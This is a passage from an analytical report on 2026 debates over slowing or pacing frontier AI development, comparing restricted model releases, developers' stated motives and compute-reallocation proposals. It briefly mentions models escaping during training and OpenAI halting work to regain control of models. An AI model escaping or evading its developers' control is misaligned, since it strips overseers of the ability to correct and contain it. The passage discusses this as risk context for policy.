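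This is close to Rao's position. Sacks and Rao both expect some restraint to be beneficial, and Sacks objects mainly to making it compulsory or collective. But liability is a weak substitute when the damage could exceed everything a company owns. A company worth a trillion dollars cannot pay for a ten-trillion-dollar disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one.

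Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject the choice between these camps. They agree that AI will transform society and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organisations to determine how fast society changes. They criticise AI executives who predict that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. In their view, some of the industry's strongest critics share this picture, because these critics also treat the speed of AI progress as what determines whether society is safe. They also criticise people who want to fit AI into existing institutions without changing them.

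They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time. Their priority is *resilience*, the ability of institutions to withstand harm, which they call the most neglected defence. Whether the policies are labelled accelerationist therefore matters less to them, because a hospital with insecure software is in danger whether a stronger model arrives in March or in May. Their view is less reassuring about the failures that worried OpenAI in the summer, because a model that escapes during training can do harm before any institution has decided to adopt it.

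### How the developers describe themselves

Amodei describes his company's course as a "middle way" between failing to build AI and building it recklessly fast. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from January, he wrote that accelerationists and safety advocates alike had failed to give people something inspiring to fight for, and he warned against "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He wanted limited rules then, and said that much stronger action would need better evidence of imminent, concrete danger. By September he thought the break-in and the faster progress since the summer provided that evidence. His policy had changed, but in the way he had said such evidence would justify.

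Anthropic went further as a company on June 4, when it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios. In the same disclosure, it said that Claude now wrote more than 80 percent of its internal code. In November Amodei still called a pause undesirable. The two positions on pausing are compatible, since one can want a pause mechanism without wanting to use it yet, but they explain why neither camp considers him one of its own.

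Axios called Altman "a leading proponent of AI acceleration" in July. In the same article, Altman said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI may have to pace development to give society "enough time" to "harden" against new capabilities. He also told reporters on Capitol Hill that pacing was in everyone's interest. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes his September 12 post, in which he wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier."

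Altman's preferred speed has changed more than his aim. In 2023 he wanted early, frequent releases so that society could adapt step by step, but by 2026 he thought the steps might be coming too quickly for that. His statements are consistent with favouring speed only as long as he believed society could keep up, although he would appear to have switched sides if classified by the speed he recommends.

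*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, as saying that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer." He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies agreed on shared standards. Some of his colleagues went further, including Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who signed the July letter and compared the expected burst of AI progress to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

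Several outsiders doubt that such statements reveal the motive. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the call for pacing may be sincere, but thinks the leading companies would also benefit from time to work through the overhangs that rapid model progress has created. A company whose customers are still learning to use its last model gives up less by delaying the next one. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, raises the possibility of self-deception, which would make even an honest executive's account of his motives unreliable. Motive is therefore a poor basis for the label, because it is nearly impossible to check and because a sincere company and a cynical one can adopt the same 14-day wait.

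### The six cases under each meaning

The table lists each restriction separately. The last column compares it with no restriction, the baseline that makes a policy look most like a slowdown.

| Case | Apparent motive | What it sped up or protected | Net effect on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Caution, and a test of staged release | Research on misuse and detection | Probably none |
| Scaling policy and Claude Opus 4 | To keep scaling, under conditions | An on-time release with filters | None known |
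| Claude Mythos | To give defenders a head start | Finding and repairing flaws | None known at Anthropic; perhaps slower followers |
| GPT-5.6 | Security for officials, a fast launch for OpenAI | Access for about 20 partners | None known |
| GPT-6 Astra | To regain control of models in research | Monitoring and isolation | Slower, by an unknown amount |
| Pacing plans | To let safety work catch up | Alignment and security work | Slower, by days to a few months |

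OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 as a precaution, so the motive is hard to call accelerationist. The net effect is less clear, because OpenAI kept building larger models and its announcement publicized what a language model could do. More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 by August 2019. If the publicity prompted some of them to do so, the staged release slightly sped up the spread of the technology.

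Campos and Hubinger could both cite the release of Claude Opus 4 in support of their views, because whether Anthropic's policy sped it up depends on the comparison. Compared with a company that had no policy, Anthropic added filters without any known delay. But it released the model sooner than a company that waited to find out whether the model crossed the weapons threshold would have, because its policy allowed release under that uncertainty.

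The restricted release of Mythos comes closest to defensive accelerationism, since Anthropic deliberately sped up the repair of security flaws and delayed attackers' access. It is a weak example of deceleration because Anthropic's staff kept using the model. Outsiders without access could not train rival models on its answers, so the restriction may have widened Anthropic's lead without slowing the company.

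The GPT-5.6 release is the clearest example of the difference between a developer's motive and a policy's effect. OpenAI wanted an immediate broad release but restricted access at the government's request. The public got the models 13 days later, and nothing suggests that OpenAI's research slowed.

With Astra, OpenAI's halts slowed the frontier, at least for a while. By reasoning like Rao's, one could still argue that the halts prevented a worse accident and a longer shutdown, and so were accelerationist in net effect, although nobody intended this. That argument relies on a guess about an accident that did not happen.

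The stated motive for Amodei's plans is to slow AI progress, at least in capabilities. The AI Futures Project estimates that the plans would have only a small effect. Compared with the pause Lifland wants, they would let development continue through years when it would otherwise stop.

### Do leaders speed up their rivals?

The dispute is partly about facts, and the factual question with the most evidence is how leading developers affect those behind them. Amodei concedes in general that leaders help their rivals. A leader can do this in several ways, and a restricted release blocks only some of them.

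Distillation is the clearest way a leading developer speeds up its rivals, and the developer can prevent it by withholding the model. But withholding the model does not stop rivals from learning what is possible. When Anthropic announced that Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws, every rival learned that the goal was within reach. A leader's success also draws money into the whole industry. Axios estimates that about 40 percent of the stock market depends on hopes for AI.

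Among the leading closed developers, the evidence of such a pull is weaker than the timing of their models suggests. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, far too soon to have built it in response. The two companies were developing similar models in parallel, and each would probably have built its own without the other. Competition may still have pushed both to spend more and move faster over the preceding years, but the short gap between these two models isn't evidence of that.

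rahulxyz cites an older example. Amodei had once said on a podcast that developers should not race ahead or build models much bigger than everyone else's. In 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which it presented as better than OpenAI's GPT-4, and people on LessWrong were confused. Amodei's remark was about size and racing, so a somewhat better model did not plainly break it. It does show how little a general statement of restraint constrains a company once a better model is ready to sell.

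Some evidence suggests that developers also push one another toward stricter policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks like Anthropic's within months of the first one. When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, Altman promised on the same day that OpenAI would "do the same." But Altman wrote that OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks, and Pachocki's call for slowdowns was public by September 6, six days before Amodei's essay. So Anthropic may have influenced the choice of evaluators more than the decision to slow down. Developers' influence on one another can also weaken policies. GovAI feared that companies would copy Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause as readily as they had copied the policy.

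### Is the time used for safety?

OpenAI's summer halts are the best evidence that developers use the time they gain. The company built much wider monitoring and moved safety work to the new secure systems first. Anthropic moved staff to alignment and security. rahulxyz overstated the case on September 28, during OpenAI's second halt, by claiming that the companies had done "approximately zero things" resembling pacing.

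His other evidence is harder to dismiss. After the companies endorsed pacing, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, all apparently better than their predecessors on standard tests. He also mentions a new Anthropic biology laboratory. Different people may work on releases and on safety, so the releases don't prove that safety work stopped, and an outsider can't tell from a list of launches and promises how a company divides its effort.

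Computing power would be easier to check than intentions. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose what they use it for and that an independent auditor verify the figures. They then want companies to move computing away from research on capabilities. Their illustration works like this:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
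| Research on capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that block misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

These figures are hypothetical. In the first column, the company uses 16 times as much computing for capabilities as for all other research. With that split, a six-week delay would give both safety and capabilities researchers six more weeks, but capabilities researchers would have 16 times the computing. After the change, the ratio is less than two to one.

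The plan also doesn't fit the usual labels. It would slow frontier development, by about a year if a 15 percent cap began in January 2027, according to Larsen and Dean's rough estimate. It would also give customers more than two and a half times as much computing as before, so someone who wants people to benefit from existing AI quickly could support it. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too little to prevent a loss of control, and would use the time to negotiate something more durable.

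No frontier company publishes audited accounts of this kind, so the best available evidence is what companies say they built during each delay, and they choose what to report.

### Does restraint win trust and faster adoption?

Rao's and Sacks's arguments both depend on restraint eventually being profitable. If customers prefer a careful developer, caution brings in revenue that funds larger training runs. Restraint would then speed up frontier development, which accelerationists would welcome and pause advocates would see as proof of their complaint.

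Anthropic's finances are consistent with the idea that a reputation for safety helps a developer commercially. In Karpf's account, the developer best known for caution was outcompeting OpenAI commercially. But better models can attract customers whatever a company's reputation for safety, and nobody has separated the two effects. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, which points the other way, at least in the short run.

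The stock market is no better a guide. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before they rose after the November essay, so some of the rise may have been a recovery that would have happened anyway. Even if the essay caused the entire rise, it would reflect investors' expectations, which could be of friendlier regulation as easily as of more trusting customers.

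Some safeguards put customers off. Biologists who used Fable 5 but got answers from a weaker model had a reason to try a competitor, and a business whose automated task stops halfway trusts the product less. A better test would compare similar customers before and after a developer tightened or loosened its restrictions, and count how many stayed, left or bought more. The companies have the data for this comparison but have not published one.

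Trust in a developer also speeds up adoption only where distrust was slowing it. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. A hospital that fully trusts Anthropic still has to wait for those trials.
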